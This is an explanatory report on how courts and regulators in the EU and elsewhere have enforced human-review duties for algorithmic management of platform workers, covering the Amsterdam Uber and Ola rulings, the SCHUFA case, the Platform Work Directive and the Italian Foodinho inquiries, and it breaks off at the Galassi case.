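# How well regulators have enforced human oversight duties on workplace algorithms

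## What the law requires of human review at work, and who enforces it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, monitoring, rating, paying, suspending or dismissing people. It has gone furthest on platforms, which are companies that organise paid work through an app, such as Uber for rides and Glovo and Deliveroo for meals. A courier may work through a platform for years without meeting a supervisor. If the platform wants to remove a courier, or its software flags possible fraud, it closes the courier's account temporarily or permanently. This is called deactivation, and it amounts to losing the job for someone who depends on the app for a living.

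Several laws require a person to make decisions that involve workplace algorithms, to check them, or to be able to reverse them. Breaches of these human oversight duties are unusually hard to detect. Unlike an unpaid wage, which a worker can spot in a bank account, a review done without any thought can leave the same record as a careful one, with a name, a time and a click on "confirm".

### Four drivers in Amsterdam

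On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case that four Uber drivers had brought after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the ruling, describes the process from suspicion to dismissal, which included four points where a human could have changed the outcome.

Uber used software named ERAF, which applied dozens of rules to look for fraud. A later case illustrates what such systems catch. Reuters reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber* that Uber suspended drivers when its systems concluded that they had taken needless detours to inflate fares, or had accepted trips they did not mean to complete. Whoever writes a rule like that is judging drivers in general, not the particular driver being flagged. If writing the rule were enough human involvement, almost every software decision would qualify.

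Someone also had to confirm the flag, and Uber said two members of its operational risk team did so under internal protocols that required them to look at facts beyond the software's output. The team worked from Kraków, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case note on the same ruling.

Uber sent three of the four drivers a message that gave no details of what they had done, and the court saw no evidence that it had otherwise contacted them or let them give their side. The fourth driver's message did describe the conduct, and Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which no one disputed. Uber told all four that the decision was final.

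The court held that Uber had used software alone to dismiss the three drivers it had not interviewed. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome and, according to WageIndicator, had not shown that their check was much more than "a purely symbolic act". For the driver whom Uber had interviewed, the court found real human intervention plausible enough, and that driver lost the point. An interview is a sensible thing to look for, but it is a low bar, because according to BDK Advokati it sufficed whether or not the interviewer had any power to keep the account open.

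### Article 22 and the ban on token gestures

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. Under its first paragraph, people have a right not to face decisions made by automated processing alone if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Automated processing includes profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate someone from their personal data, for instance their reliability or conduct. Losing an Uber account met the threshold on both grounds, because it ended a contract and cut off an income.

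The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the data controller (the organisation that determines why and how it uses the data), if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where a controller relies on contract or consent, paragraph 3 requires it to provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Even under these exceptions, paragraph 4 prohibits decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits the use for reasons of substantial public interest.

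A platform therefore has two lawful ways to proceed. It can involve a person before the decision is made, so that the ban does not apply, or it can let the software decide under an exception and have a person review the decision afterwards for anyone who asks. The exceptions are less secure than they look, because a worker who needs the income can hardly refuse consent, and it is doubtful that a platform needs to dismiss people by software to perform its contract with them. This is one reason companies in these disputes tend to argue that a human was involved all along.

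Lawyers long disagreed about how to read Article 22. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) sets out the two readings: a prohibition that binds the company whatever the worker does, or a right that has no effect until the worker invokes it. The difference matters for enforcement because, under the second reading, a company commits no breach if a driver never objects because they don't know that software made the decision. The EU's data protection authorities took the first view, and the Court of Justice of the EU followed in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

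Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely", which the GDPR does not define. The authorities tried to define it in a guideline known as WP251, revised in February 2018, which is not binding, though courts rely on it. Under the guideline, a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's output to individuals and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", a phrase quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD). The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Under the guideline, companies should also record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in the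 risk assessment that the GDPR requires for such systems. Article 22 does not apply if the software produces a recommendation and a person reviews it and weighs other factors before deciding.

The after-the-fact review that paragraph 3 provides for must meet similar requirements. The ICO, the UK's data protection authority, stressed that these safeguards cannot be merely token either, and cited the guideline's requirement of a thorough assessment by someone able to change the outcome.

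Meaningful human intervention is review by a person with the authority, competence and information to change the outcome. The reviewer also needs enough time, because authority is of little use to someone with ten seconds per case. The guideline sets no minimum review time and no reversal rate below which review becomes a sham, so an enforcer has to argue each case from its circumstances. Seven years later, according to *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), meaningful intervention still had no full definition.

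The law also gives platforms an incentive to add a human reviewer. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to information about the logic of automated decisions, but the Amsterdam court limited that right to decisions covered by Article 22. Under that reading, a platform that adds a reviewer escapes both Article 22's ban and the duty to explain, and the worker loses the information needed to show that the reviewer did nothing. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the ruling, objects that an algorithm can be decisive even when a person formally makes the final decision, and that the worker needs an explanation then too. The Austrian authority had taken the broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

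### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since adopted the Platform Work Directive, which is not limited to decisions made "solely" by automated systems (EUR-Lex, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). Its algorithmic rules cover systems that "take or support" significant decisions, even when a human makes the final decision. They apply to people who work through platforms, whether or not they are employees.

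Article 10 gives platforms three duties. At least every two years, they must evaluate, with workers' representatives, how individual decisions that the systems take or support affect people, including their working conditions and equal treatment. They must also employ enough staff for this oversight, with the competence, training and authority to do it, "including for overriding automated decisions". The law protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, whereas Article 22 does not protect a reviewer who often overrules the software. Finally, under Article 10(5), a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that causes equivalent harm, with no exception for contract or consent.

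Under Article 11, a worker can demand an explanation of any decision that such a system took or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person who has the competence and authority to do so. For suspensions, terminations, refusals to pay and similar decisions, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. On request, it must review a decision and send a precise, substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it cannot.

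The new law's drafting leaves gaps. Article 11(3) requires correction within two weeks of the decision's adoption, but the deadline for the reply runs from the worker's request. On a literal reading, a driver who asks for review on the tenth day may still be waiting for an answer when the correction deadline passes. Article 11 also excludes people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediaries. Article 10(5) does not define what it means for a human to "take" a decision, and an employee who presses a button beside the software's recommendation has, in some sense, taken it. The text requires competence and authority of the contact persons and of those who oversee and evaluate the systems, but it covers whoever decides on the suspension only by inference. The question of whether human involvement is only a token gesture is therefore likely to come up again.

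The rules are weaker for pay and work allocation than for suspension. A platform may let software set the price of a ride, subject to the duties of periodic evaluation, explanation and review on request. There is a dispute over whether Article 22 already forbids this. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim from 2026, a foundation acting for drivers argues that Uber's automated fares and trip allocation are solely automated decisions with significant effects.

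Platforms do not have to obey a directive's duties until member states write them into national law, and the deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026. Almost all the evidence on enforcement therefore concerns Article 22 and national labour law.

Laws outside the EU take different approaches. The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use software to screen candidates for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates, but it does not require a human reviewer. Seattle requires platforms to give workers advance notice of deactivation, disclose the records behind the decision and let workers challenge it. Australia treats deactivation much as it treats unfair dismissal. Since 2025, eligible platform workers have been able to go to the Fair Work Commission, a national tribunal,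 which considers whether the platform had a valid reason and followed a fair process, and can order it to restore the account. An Australian driver can win even if a conscientious human manager made the decision but got the facts wrong, whereas the same driver would have no claim under Article 22, which does not cover wrong decisions made by a person.

### The enforcers

The main enforcer in each EU country is its data protection authority, an independent public body. It can demand documents and access to systems, order a company to change or stop what it does with data, and impose fines. The maximum fine for breaching Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 24 of the Directive applies the same maximum to breaches of its rules on algorithmic management.

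Labour inspectors enter workplaces, question workers and examine records. Depending on the country, they can impose fines, claim unpaid social contributions or reclassify nominally self-employed couriers as employees. They are interested in algorithms partly as evidence of employment, because software that directs and punishes workers is a sign that the company using it is their employer.

Courts act when somebody sues, and their orders can give an individual driver a remedy that a fine paid to the state does not. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes a default judgment that annulled deactivations and gave Uber a week to take the drivers back. Courts can also order disclosure and back the order with a periodic penalty payment, which grows until the party complies. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for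 failure to comply*, a press release from ADCU, the drivers' union in the Amsterdam case, reports a penalty of €4,000 a day, without a cap.

Three other kinds of enforcer have an indirect role. Prosecutors can treat extreme working conditions as a crime, and in Italy they can ask a court to put a company suspected of labour exploitation under an outside administrator. Competition authorities can fine companies for cartels and abuses of market power, so they deal with an algorithm only where it harms competition or, in countries where they also enforce consumer law, where the company misleads the public about it. City agencies in the United States enforce municipal ordinances through civil penalties and, under some ordinances, compensation for workers.

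These remits overlap, and the Directive does not define the boundaries between them. Article 24 makes data protection authorities responsible for the rules on algorithmic management "as far as data-protection matters are concerned", and requires them and the other national authorities to cooperate and exchange information. If a platform fails to train its reviewers, or punishes one for overruling the software, that could be a data protection matter, a labour matter or both.

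Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the data protection authority of the country where a company has its main European establishment leads any cross-border case. A worker complains to the authority in their own country, which passes the complaint to the lead authority to investigate and write a draft decision. The other authorities concerned then have four weeks to object. If they and the lead authority cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all of them sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote. The authority that received the complaint may keep it if it concerns only that authority's own territory and the lead authority does not take it over.

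CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes one such case. In 2020 the CNIL, the French authority, received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority had jurisdiction to investigate because Uber's main establishment is in the Netherlands, while the CNIL helped with the checks and later examined the draft decision. This arrangement lets a company deal mainly with one regulator and avoid conflicting orders, but it also makes a French driver's protection depend on the Dutch authority's staff and priorities. Courts, labour inspectorates and prosecutors are outside the arrangement and can act without waiting for it.

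### Judging whether a duty is well enforced

A large fine makes news, but it does not establish that a duty is well enforced. Five questions have to go together:

1. Was the breach detected?
2. Was it proved?
3. How long did that take?
4. Did the sanction stand?
5. Did the practice change?

Known cases are least reliable as a guide to detection, because they leave out the breaches that nobody noticed. It also matters who detects a breach. In the Amsterdam case, the drivers did so with a union's support, but most people who lose an account have neither the money nor the stamina to do the same. A breach is proved when an authority or court finds, after hearing the company's response, that the human review did not happen or was only a formality. Delay is measured from the event, because a driver who wins after three years has had to find other work in the meantime. A sanction stands if it survives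 appeal and the company pays or obeys. The duty exists to change practice, but that change is the hardest result to observe from outside, because a platform can rewrite its protocols in a week and go on deciding as before.

How well an authority does on these tests depends largely on state capacity, meaning its practical ability to detect, prove and stop breaches. That takes staff, skills, money and time as well as legal powers. Article 21 of the Directive lets courts and authorities order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, but someone must know which logs to request and how to read them. Article 6 requires states to provide training and expertise in algorithmic management to the authorities that check whether platform workers are really employees. The Directive has no equivalent clause for the authorities that check human oversight, which must rely on the GDPR's general requirement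 that states resource their data protection authorities properly.

The other obstacle is compliance theatre by companies, meaning procedures that look like compliance but leave the regulated conduct unchanged, such as review by someone who never changes anything. The idea owes most to the American sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Those laws forbade discrimination without spelling out what an employer had to do. In a 1992 article and in *Working Law* (2016), Edelman showed that employers set up visible structures such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these improved matters, but others were merely symbolic. Judges gradually came to treat the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so the firms had in effect helped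 write the standard by which courts judged them. This can happen without cynicism, since a personnel manager may sincerely believe in a grievance procedure that has never helped anyone. Companies could likewise meet a duty of "meaningful" human review with ineffective procedures if the duty includes no measure of what is meaningful.

Theatre is different from honest failure, in which a competent reviewer with enough time and real authority examines the case and still misses the software's mistake. It is also different from open refusal, in which a company contests the duty or does not carry out an order. The Amsterdam litigation later provided an example of open refusal. According to the union, after the 2023 ruling Uber supplied further information only about the human review that the court had already dismissed as symbolic, and argued again that the decisions had not been automated.

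If a company refuses to comply, the remedy is penalties that grow until it does. If it tries in good faith but its reviews fail, it needs better tools or a different division of labour between person and machine. If the review is only for show, an inspector needs to look past the formal procedure and check what reviewers actually do. The inspector cannot distinguish these cases by counting reversals. A reviewer who has never overturned a flag may be rubber-stamping, deferring in good faith to software that presents its results as more certain than they are, or checking flags that are nearly all correct. The inspector would need to know how long each review took, what the reviewer could see on the screen, and what happened to the flags that later proved wrong, and the platform holds those records, if anyone does.

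## What courts have decided when workers sued

In April 2023, the Amsterdam appeal court reversed a March 2021 judgment in which a lower court had accepted Uber's word that people, not software, closed the drivers' accounts. Both courts were judging the same past conduct by Uber's reviewers, but they reached different results because they differed in how much proof they required from Uber.

### Opposite findings within weeks

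The drivers sued Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, with support from the ADCU union and Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group that helps platform workers obtain their data. Many of the drivers worked in Britain, but they could sue in Amsterdam because each company had a Dutch subsidiary that was responsible for the data.

On 24 February 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ruled for six Uber drivers by default because Uber failed to appear, according to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021). The court declared that the dismissals rested solely on automated processing and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers and pay €150,000 in fines and compensation. Uber said it had learned of the case only in April because the union's lawyers had not followed proper procedure. UK Human Rights Blog dates the judgment to 14 April, the day of the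 ITV report.

On 11 March the same court ruled on the claims of four other drivers, and this time Uber presented a defence. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud and that it closed an account only after two employees of its risk team had agreed, a detail recorded in WageIndicator's *March 2021*. The drivers did not dispute this. In Dutch civil procedure, a statement that the other party does not contest counts as proven, as Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explained in *The Ola & Uber judgments* (2021). The court therefore found no solely automated decision and refused the drivers any information about the logic of the algorithm.

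So in little more than two weeks, the same court found in one judgment that Uber's software had dismissed drivers and in another that Uber's staff had. Neither finding is good evidence about the reviewers in Kraków, because in each case one side's account went unopposed. Gellert and colleagues, three specialists in technology law, thought the March judgment was clear-cut about the staff's role because a whole team had made the decisions. They had only the company's description to go on, so they had no more reason than the judge to doubt the reviewers.

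In March 2021, Uber did have to give the drivers the data on the alleged fraud behind the deactivations and data about individual ratings, according to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers.

Article 22 also requires that a decision have a legal or similarly significant effect, and most of the companies' other systems did not meet that requirement. The court held that the drivers had not adequately explained why the software that matches Uber's passengers with drivers had a significant effect. It reached a similar conclusion about Ola's earnings profiles, detection of irregularities and allocation of trips, although it accepted that these had some influence on how drivers behaved. Only Ola's penalties qualified, because the system automatically deducted money from drivers when it classed a ride as invalid, which the court held affected their rights under the contract. Ola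 had to disclose the main criteria and the part they played in the decision. Gellert and colleagues knew of no earlier case in Europe in which a court had recognised a right to such information.

A deduction for a single ride counted as a significant decision, but the automated assignment of rides to drivers did not.

Ola and Uber had also attacked the drivers' motives. Ola said the drivers wanted the data to set up a data trust, a pool managed on their behalf, and to improve their legal position. Uber said they were collecting evidence against it and building their bargaining power. The companies were probably right about these motives, but according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the court replied that people who ask for their own data do not, in principle, have to give a reason.

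### What Uber could not show on appeal

On appeal, the court asked what the two employees had contributed. According to WageIndicator, it had no examples or figures showing that the risk team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and decided their cases based on those conversations. Such cases would have been the natural proof, since a reviewer who sometimes listens to drivers and lets them back on the app leaves a record of reopened accounts. Only Uber could have produced that record.

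The union later described the ruling as finding that the review was "nothing more than a symbolic act", which goes further than the court did. Nobody observed the team at work or counted its reversals, so the judgment establishes only that Uber could not substantiate its human review for three drivers, not that the team never changed an outcome. The court's approach to the burden of proof is more useful for enforcement. Workers can almost never show what a reviewer did in an office in another country, and under the appeal court's approach they do not have to, as long as they dispute the company's account.

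As a general method, this favors companies that keep thorough records, even if the reviews they document are empty. The driver whom Uber had interviewed lost on this point, under the same protocols and the same risk team.

The court issued two other rulings that day, which covered more than dismissal. According to WageIndicator, one dealt with Uber's "batched matching", which pairs drivers with passengers, its "upfront pricing", which sets the fare for a trip, and its average ratings. The other dealt with Ola's allocation of journeys, its earnings profiles and a "fraud probability score" for each driver, according to a second WageIndicator note. Metikoš reports that the court granted most of the requests. Because the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions under Article 22, it must have regarded the systems it ordered the companies to explain as solely automated and significant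 in their effects. Two years earlier, the law in Amsterdam had reached penalties on single rides but not the systems that set drivers' income.

### Fraud, trade secrets and an unpaid explanation

Uber and Ola also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, and Uber cited security as well. The security argument has some merit, because a driver who knows exactly how long a detour must be before the software flags it can keep detours just below that length. Dutch law allows a company to refuse access where this is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The court held that refusing all access was neither necessary nor proportionate, since the companies could disclose part of the information and withhold the rest.

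They had to disclose the factors that went into the decision and their respective weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. For these parties, this settled an academic dispute over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued in 2017 that it does not, because it entitles people only to a general account of how a system works, given before the system decides anything. Metikoš reads the Amsterdam court as requiring an explanation of the particular decision. The practical argument for such a right is that Article 22 gives people the right to contest a decision, and they cannot contest grounds they do not know.

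On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had failed to obey the order for two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. Uber therefore owed €584,000 in periodic penalty payments, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, to the drivers rather than the state. The court found Uber's explanation for a third driver adequate, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023). The union's press release omits this finding.

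According to ADCU, Uber had sent nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic for the other two. Uber also repeated the trade secret defence it had already lost. The judge wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its "business and revenue model". The judge refused to suspend or cap the penalties, because a high and open-ended sum could give Uber enough reason to comply.

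Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record kept by an EU agency, confirms the sum and the daily rate. The record was last updated on 10 October 2023, two years and seven months after the first judgment. It mentions neither a payment nor a further ruling, so it is uncertain whether the drivers ever received the money or the explanation. The order Uber was resisting required an explanation but did not reopen anyone's account.

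### What the EU's highest court added

The Amsterdam judges had to decide for themselves how much influence a human reviewer must have over a decision and how far companies can rely on trade secrets to withhold information. The Court of Justice of the EU has since ruled on both questions in two cases about credit scores.

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, began when a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had given her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision.

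The Court held that calculating the score was itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned that, if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe the customer no explanation and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

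Under the SCHUFA test, as described in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Article 22 applies if the final decision rests decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. This goes further than the authorities' guideline, which focuses mainly on whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result. An employee may have both and still follow the software every time. People tend to trust a computer's output more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias, and the same article criticizes the law on Article 22 for overlooking it so far. The SCHUFA test addresses at least some of its effects, because it covers reviewers who sincerely defer to the software as well as those who are there for show.

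It is less clear how well the test applies to deactivation. In SCHUFA, one company produced the score and another made the decision, which created the gap in protection that concerned the Court. Uber does both and could explain both, so a platform could argue that the ruling does not cover it. That argument looks weak, because drivers need the same protection and the wording of Article 22 does not depend on how many companies are involved. If the test does apply, the obvious evidence is the share of fraud flags that end in a closed account. A platform might reply that its staff confirm nearly all flags because nearly all flags are right. That would be a good defence to a charge of careless review, but it seems irrelevant under SCHUFA, where the test is how far the outcome depends on the software.

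The leading case on explanations is Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her to what extent different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough. A driver whose account was closed over alleged needless detours could then be told which trips had counted against them and how many fewer would have kept the account open.

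A company that claims trade secrets must now show the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests case by case. Member states may not pass laws that let trade secrets prevail as a general rule. This is stricter than the 2023 Amsterdam approach, which would have let the companies choose which part to disclose, at least at first. It also relies heavily on the judge or official to understand the material.

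Metikoš (2025) has called the ruling a Pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest AI. In *A Procedural Sedative* (2025), Metikoš still counts the right to an explanation among the most important remedies that individuals have. These views are compatible. The October 2023 penalty case shows how much effort it can take to obtain an explanation, and the driver must then still prove that the decision was wrong. The EU's AI Act contains its own right to an explanation but leaves many questions about it open, and the older GDPR cases may serve as a guide, according to Metikoš and Ausloos in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (2025).

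### The claim over Uber's pay algorithm

Uber could at least point to its risk team in the deactivation cases, but it has no comparable team for fares, and a newer claim challenges the software that sets drivers' pay. In November 2025 the foundation WIE International sent Uber a letter before action, demanding that it stop using AI-driven "dynamic pay". European trade unions are cooperating with the foundation, and ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025) estimated that the practice might affect 100,000 drivers in the UK alone. By early September 2026 the foundation had brought a collective action in Amsterdam, which could be worth billions of euros, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

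The class covers everyone who has driven at least one trip through Uber since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. An official extract from the writ, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, sets out three complaints. The first is that Uber's systems set drivers' fees and allocate trips without human intervention, in breach of Article 22, and that no exception applies. The second is that Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' data without a legal basis. The third is that it sent their data to the United States between August 2021 and November 2023 without the required safeguards. The foundation wants Uber to stop the first two practices, destroy the data it used for them and pay compensation.

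It commissioned the economic consultancy Oxera to estimate the losses. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers had come to earn less per hour, with an average fall of €7,508 a year. In the British data, the share was 66.7% and the average fall £5,337. These figures are preliminary, come from one side's expert, and cover drivers who had requested their records, who may well have been unhappier with their pay than others. Uber has "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

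If the case gets to judgment, the court will have to decide whether setting a fare counts as a decision with significant effects, given that each fare is small but a year's fares add up to a substantial income. The 2023 appeal rulings help the drivers on this point. Uber's most likely defence is that it needs automated pricing to perform its contract, because no human could price millions of trips. Even if that is true, the contract exception would still require Uber to offer human review to drivers who ask for it.

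### When discrimination law does the work

Workers have also won cases about algorithms without using Article 22. Three branches of the trade union confederation CGIL challenged the system that Deliveroo's Italian couriers used to book shifts, and a court in Bologna ruled in their favour on 31 December 2020. Every Monday the booking calendar opened in three steps, at 11:00, 15:00 and 17:00. Couriers with the best statistics could choose first, and the good shifts had often gone by late afternoon. The statistics measured participation in the busiest weekend hours and reliability, which fell when a courier missed a booked shift or cancelled it less than 24 hours ahead.

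Deliveroo's booking software lowered a courier's ranking for missing a shift, whether the courier had been on strike, been ill or overslept. The court held that this was indirect discrimination, meaning a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage, here workers who exercised their right to strike. It ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publicise the ruling. Deliveroo had replaced the booking system some weeks earlier, so the judgment itself changed little in how couriers got their shifts.

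In discrimination cases, the claimant needs only to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the company then has to rebut them. Deliveroo did not explain in any detail how its ranking worked, so the court could rule against the system without having seen its inner workings. The court also noticed that Deliveroo did correct the statistics when a courier had been injured in an accident on the job or when the app had failed. Since the company could intervene in those cases, not correcting them for strikes was a choice, and the court could treat the missing human correction as part of the wrong.

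In judgment no. 231 of 12 March 2024, the Turin labour court dealt with the score that Glovo used to rank couriers. The Italian data protection authority had already examined that score in its decisions on Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary.

Other cases in Italy and Spain involved rights to information. In 2020 a Palermo court recognised a courier as an employee, the first such ruling for a platform worker in Italy. *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, a study of ten EU countries (Gaudio and Nogarede, 2025), reports that the courier had first used the GDPR's right of access to collect the evidence. Italian law now also entitles unions to information about algorithmic management, and CGIL has enforced this right against platforms in Palermo and Turin. In July 2025 Spain's National Court found that a company had violated trade union freedom by not telling workers' representatives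 about the algorithms it used to manage staff. None of this requires a company to put a human in charge of its algorithms, but a union that knows how a system works can ask better questions about who checks it.

### Which disputes reach a judge

The European Working Conditions Survey of 2024 found that algorithmic management influenced the work of 42.3% of EU workers. Yet Gaudio and Nogarede found only a handful of cases about it in their ten countries, nearly all against large platforms or Amazon. They found hardly any on Article 22 outside the platform economy. They may have missed some, since many lower-court rulings are unpublished and labour judges often rely on familiar national law even when a data protection argument is available. Still, the gap between the number of workers affected and the number of cases is far too large for unpublished rulings to explain.

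The cases are not a random sample, because unions or campaigners backed the Amsterdam and Bologna litigation and had their own reasons for choosing those cases. Gaudio and Nogarede describe data protection claims as a way to mobilise and recruit workers in sectors where unions are weak. Such organisations will naturally prefer a sympathetic driver and a shocking dismissal. The drivers' success in 2023 therefore does not show that most human reviews at platforms are empty. Evidence about a procedure, however, applies to other drivers too. The same risk team in Kraków handled other drivers' cases, so if Uber had no example of a conversation that changed an outcome, that absence is relevant to more people than the three who won.

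A judgment between a company and a few drivers does not by itself oblige the company to treat anyone else differently. In 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over its practice of automatic deactivation more widely. The CNIL announced the fine, which Uber disputes.

One advantage of courts is that they can make a company produce documents or bear the consequences of not producing them. Many continental legal systems lack the formal disclosure stage of a British or American lawsuit, so workers have used access requests under the GDPR instead. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, as it stood in late 2025, could narrow this route by letting companies charge for a request or refuse it if the person "exploits" the right for purposes other than data protection. Uber and Ola made essentially that argument in 2021 and lost. Gaudio and Nogarede object that the EU's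 highest court has already held that people need not justify such requests, and that the right of access is one of the few data rights workers have enforced with some success.

Companies can also keep the evidence out of court by settling. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire, had to take selfies so that facial recognition software could confirm who was using the account. The checks became more frequent, the software repeatedly failed to match the pictures, and in 2021 Uber removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches". He asked for a human to look at the photographs and later brought a claim for race discrimination, arguing that such software works less well on Black faces. The ADCU and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, helped fund the claim. Uber tried and failed to have the employment tribunal throw it out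 early.

The parties settled in March 2024. Manjang, who was by then working for Uber Eats again, received money. Uber admitted nothing. It said that its identity checks included "robust human review" and that automated facial verification was not the reason Manjang lost access. The tribunal had scheduled a full hearing for that November, where Manjang's lawyers could have asked who had reviewed the photographs and what they had seen.

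## How Italian inspectors tested Glovo's claims of human review

An inspecting authority, unlike a court, does not need a worker to pursue a case until it is heard. It can go to the company's office, watch an employee log in and copy the data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has done this in two inquiries into Foodinho, which runs Glovo in Italy. In the later inquiry, it examined a platform's records in much more depth than the Amsterdam courts had, and it checked how Foodinho had produced its evidence of human review.

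### A fine that took more than four years to become final

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), issued on 10 June, followed a two-day visit in July 2019. Employees opened the company's systems in front of the inspectors, while a lawyer for the Spanish parent company, GlovoApp23, joined by phone from Barcelona. Foodinho explained that its software calculated an "excellence" score for each courier from the last 50 orders. Work at busy times counted for 35% of the score, "productivity of the platform" for 35%, customers' ratings for 15%, orders delivered for 10% and ratings from shops and restaurants for 5%. Couriers with higher scores saw the booking calendar earlier, though Foodinho kept some places in each time slot open to everyone.

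Foodinho said its scoring was generally automated once it had set the parameters by hand. Its staff could step in, for example when a courier complained about a bad rating. But the authority found no procedure through which couriers could obtain human intervention or contest a decision, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021), a summary by an Italian labour law site. The authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to provide for human intervention and to check that its booking and allocation algorithms did not discriminate.

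Foodinho went to court, and on 12 April 2022 a Milan judge annulled the decision because the fine was excessive. The fine was 7.29% of Foodinho's annual worldwide turnover, according to *Italian Supreme Court judges have the authority to review and potentially revise*, a note by the law firm Portolano Cavallo. The legal commentary *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice* explains that the judge annulled the whole decision because they believed the law gave the court no power to reduce the fine.

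The authority appealed directly to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, which set aside the Milan judgment on 22 September 2023 and sent the case back. It held that a judge may change the amount of a GDPR fine as well as annul it. The court's official summary, *Privacy* (Corte di Cassazione, 2023), treats 4% of turnover as a separate limit from the fixed maximum of €20 million. Because the higher limit applies, a company with a turnover of about €36 million, the amount implied by the Milan figure, can be fined up to €20 million.

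Foodinho never took the case back to the lower court, and the €2.6 million fine became final. This must have happened after December 2023, more than four years after the inspection, because in that month Foodinho still described the fine as under appeal and asked the authority to suspend its new inquiry until the courts had ruled.

The annulment also complicates the later case. The authority carried out all its next inspections at Foodinho between December 2022 and July 2023, while the Milan judgment was in force. When the authority fined Foodinho again, it treated the company's lack of significant change in handling couriers' data since 2021 as an aggravating factor. This was reasonable, because Foodinho had to obey the GDPR throughout, but for seventeen months the company could cite a judgment that had annulled the authority's earlier order.

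### The message to Sebastian Galassi

Sebastian Galassi, a Glovo courier, died after a road accident during a delivery in Florence on 1 October 2022. Two days later, Glovo sent a message to his account saying it had deactivated the account for failure to comply with the terms and conditions. His family made the message public, newspapers reported it, and the authority opened an inquiry on its own initiative.

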